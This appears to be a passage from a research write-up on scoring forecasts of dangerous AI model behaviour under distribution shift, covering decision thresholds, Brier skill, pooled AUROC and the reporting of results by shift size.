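A developer who acts on a forecast can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm might mean a needless week of testing, while a miss might mean releasing a dangerous model. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, acting on a forecast of p is worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)F, or

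p > F/(F + M).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act on any risk above 1/20, or 5%. This assumes the probabilities are accurate, which is another reason to check them.

Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and each forecaster flags every model it gives more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. One false alarm counts as a loss of 1.

| Policy | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Total cost |
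|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Behavioral forecast | 2 | 30 | 68 |
| Behavioral and internal forecast | 1 | 40 | 59 |

Internal evidence makes the decisions less accurate in this example, with 41 mistakes instead of 32, but it lowers the total loss by 9. It catches one more dangerous model but raises ten more false alarms, so it is worth using only if one miss is worse than ten false alarms. The reduction in loss must also outweigh the resources needed to obtain the internal evidence.

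Often nobody knows exactly how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Flores and colleagues show that the Brier score is an average over every possible ratio of the two harms, all weighted equally. The log score gives more weight to extreme ratios. Both include ratios that no developer would consider, so Flores and colleagues also derive versions limited to a plausible range. If a miss is between 9 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm, only decision thresholds from 1% to 10% matter. A forecaster who got better at telling 60% risks from 80% risks would improve their ordinary Brier score, but the developer would still make the same decisions.

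### Results by size of shift

The case for internal evidence rests mainly on large shifts, where behavioral patterns are most likely to break. An average over all cases can obscure the uplift on those shifts. If 320 cases involve a small shift and 80 a large one, an uplift of 0.05 on the large shifts and none on the small ones gives an average of 0.01. An uplift of 0.0125 on the small shifts and none on the large ones gives the same average, but it would not support the idea that mechanisms persist where behavioral patterns break.

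The experiment by Huang and colleagues on naming a city's country is a good model for reporting because it gives separate results for Vietnam and Suriname. The causal method only matched output confidence under the milder shift but clearly beat it under the stronger one. An average would have shown an advantage without showing that it came from the stronger shift.

Organizers should define the size of a shift from the inputs, before anyone runs the test. In a CoinRun contest, it could be the distance between the coin and the wall, or the number of level features that differ from training. Defining it by how much the agent's behavior changed would select cases by their outcome, and a forecaster who always predicted change would do well on the "large" shifts.

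Raw Brier scores are not comparable between shift sizes. If 2% of agents fail under a small shift and 50% under a large one, always forecasting those rates gives scores of 0.0196 and 0.25. A forecaster who scores 0.019 and 0.15 seems to do much worse on the large shift, but their skill, the fraction by which they reduce the baseline score, is 0.40 there and only 0.03 on the small shift.

Pooling cases can also inflate the AUROC. In AlignmentForecastBench, forecasting each case with the base rate of its failure mode gives an AUROC of 0.713 over all cases, but exactly 0.5 among cases with the same failure mode, because they all get the same forecast. A forecaster who knew only that large shifts cause more failures would also score well on the pooled cases, but would do no better than chance among shifts of the same size.

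The benchmark also suggests where internals might improve the forecasts. The learned combination ranks cases that share a dataset no better than a forecaster who knows only the base rates and the model's starting behavior (both have an AUROC of 0.841). Reading the data helps show which datasets are dangerous, but not which models will react badly to a given one. Activations differ between models, so the most informative test of internals is to compare cases with the same dataset and failure mode but different models.

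Dividing the cases by shift size leaves fewer in each group and makes every estimate noisier. If the organizers run each agent under every size of shift, they keep the full number of agents at each size and can test directly whether the uplift grows with the shift. They should name the uplift at the largest shift as the main result before the contest starts, because testing five shift sizes separately at the 5% level gives up to a 23% chance of at least one "significant" result if the tests are independent and internals make no difference.
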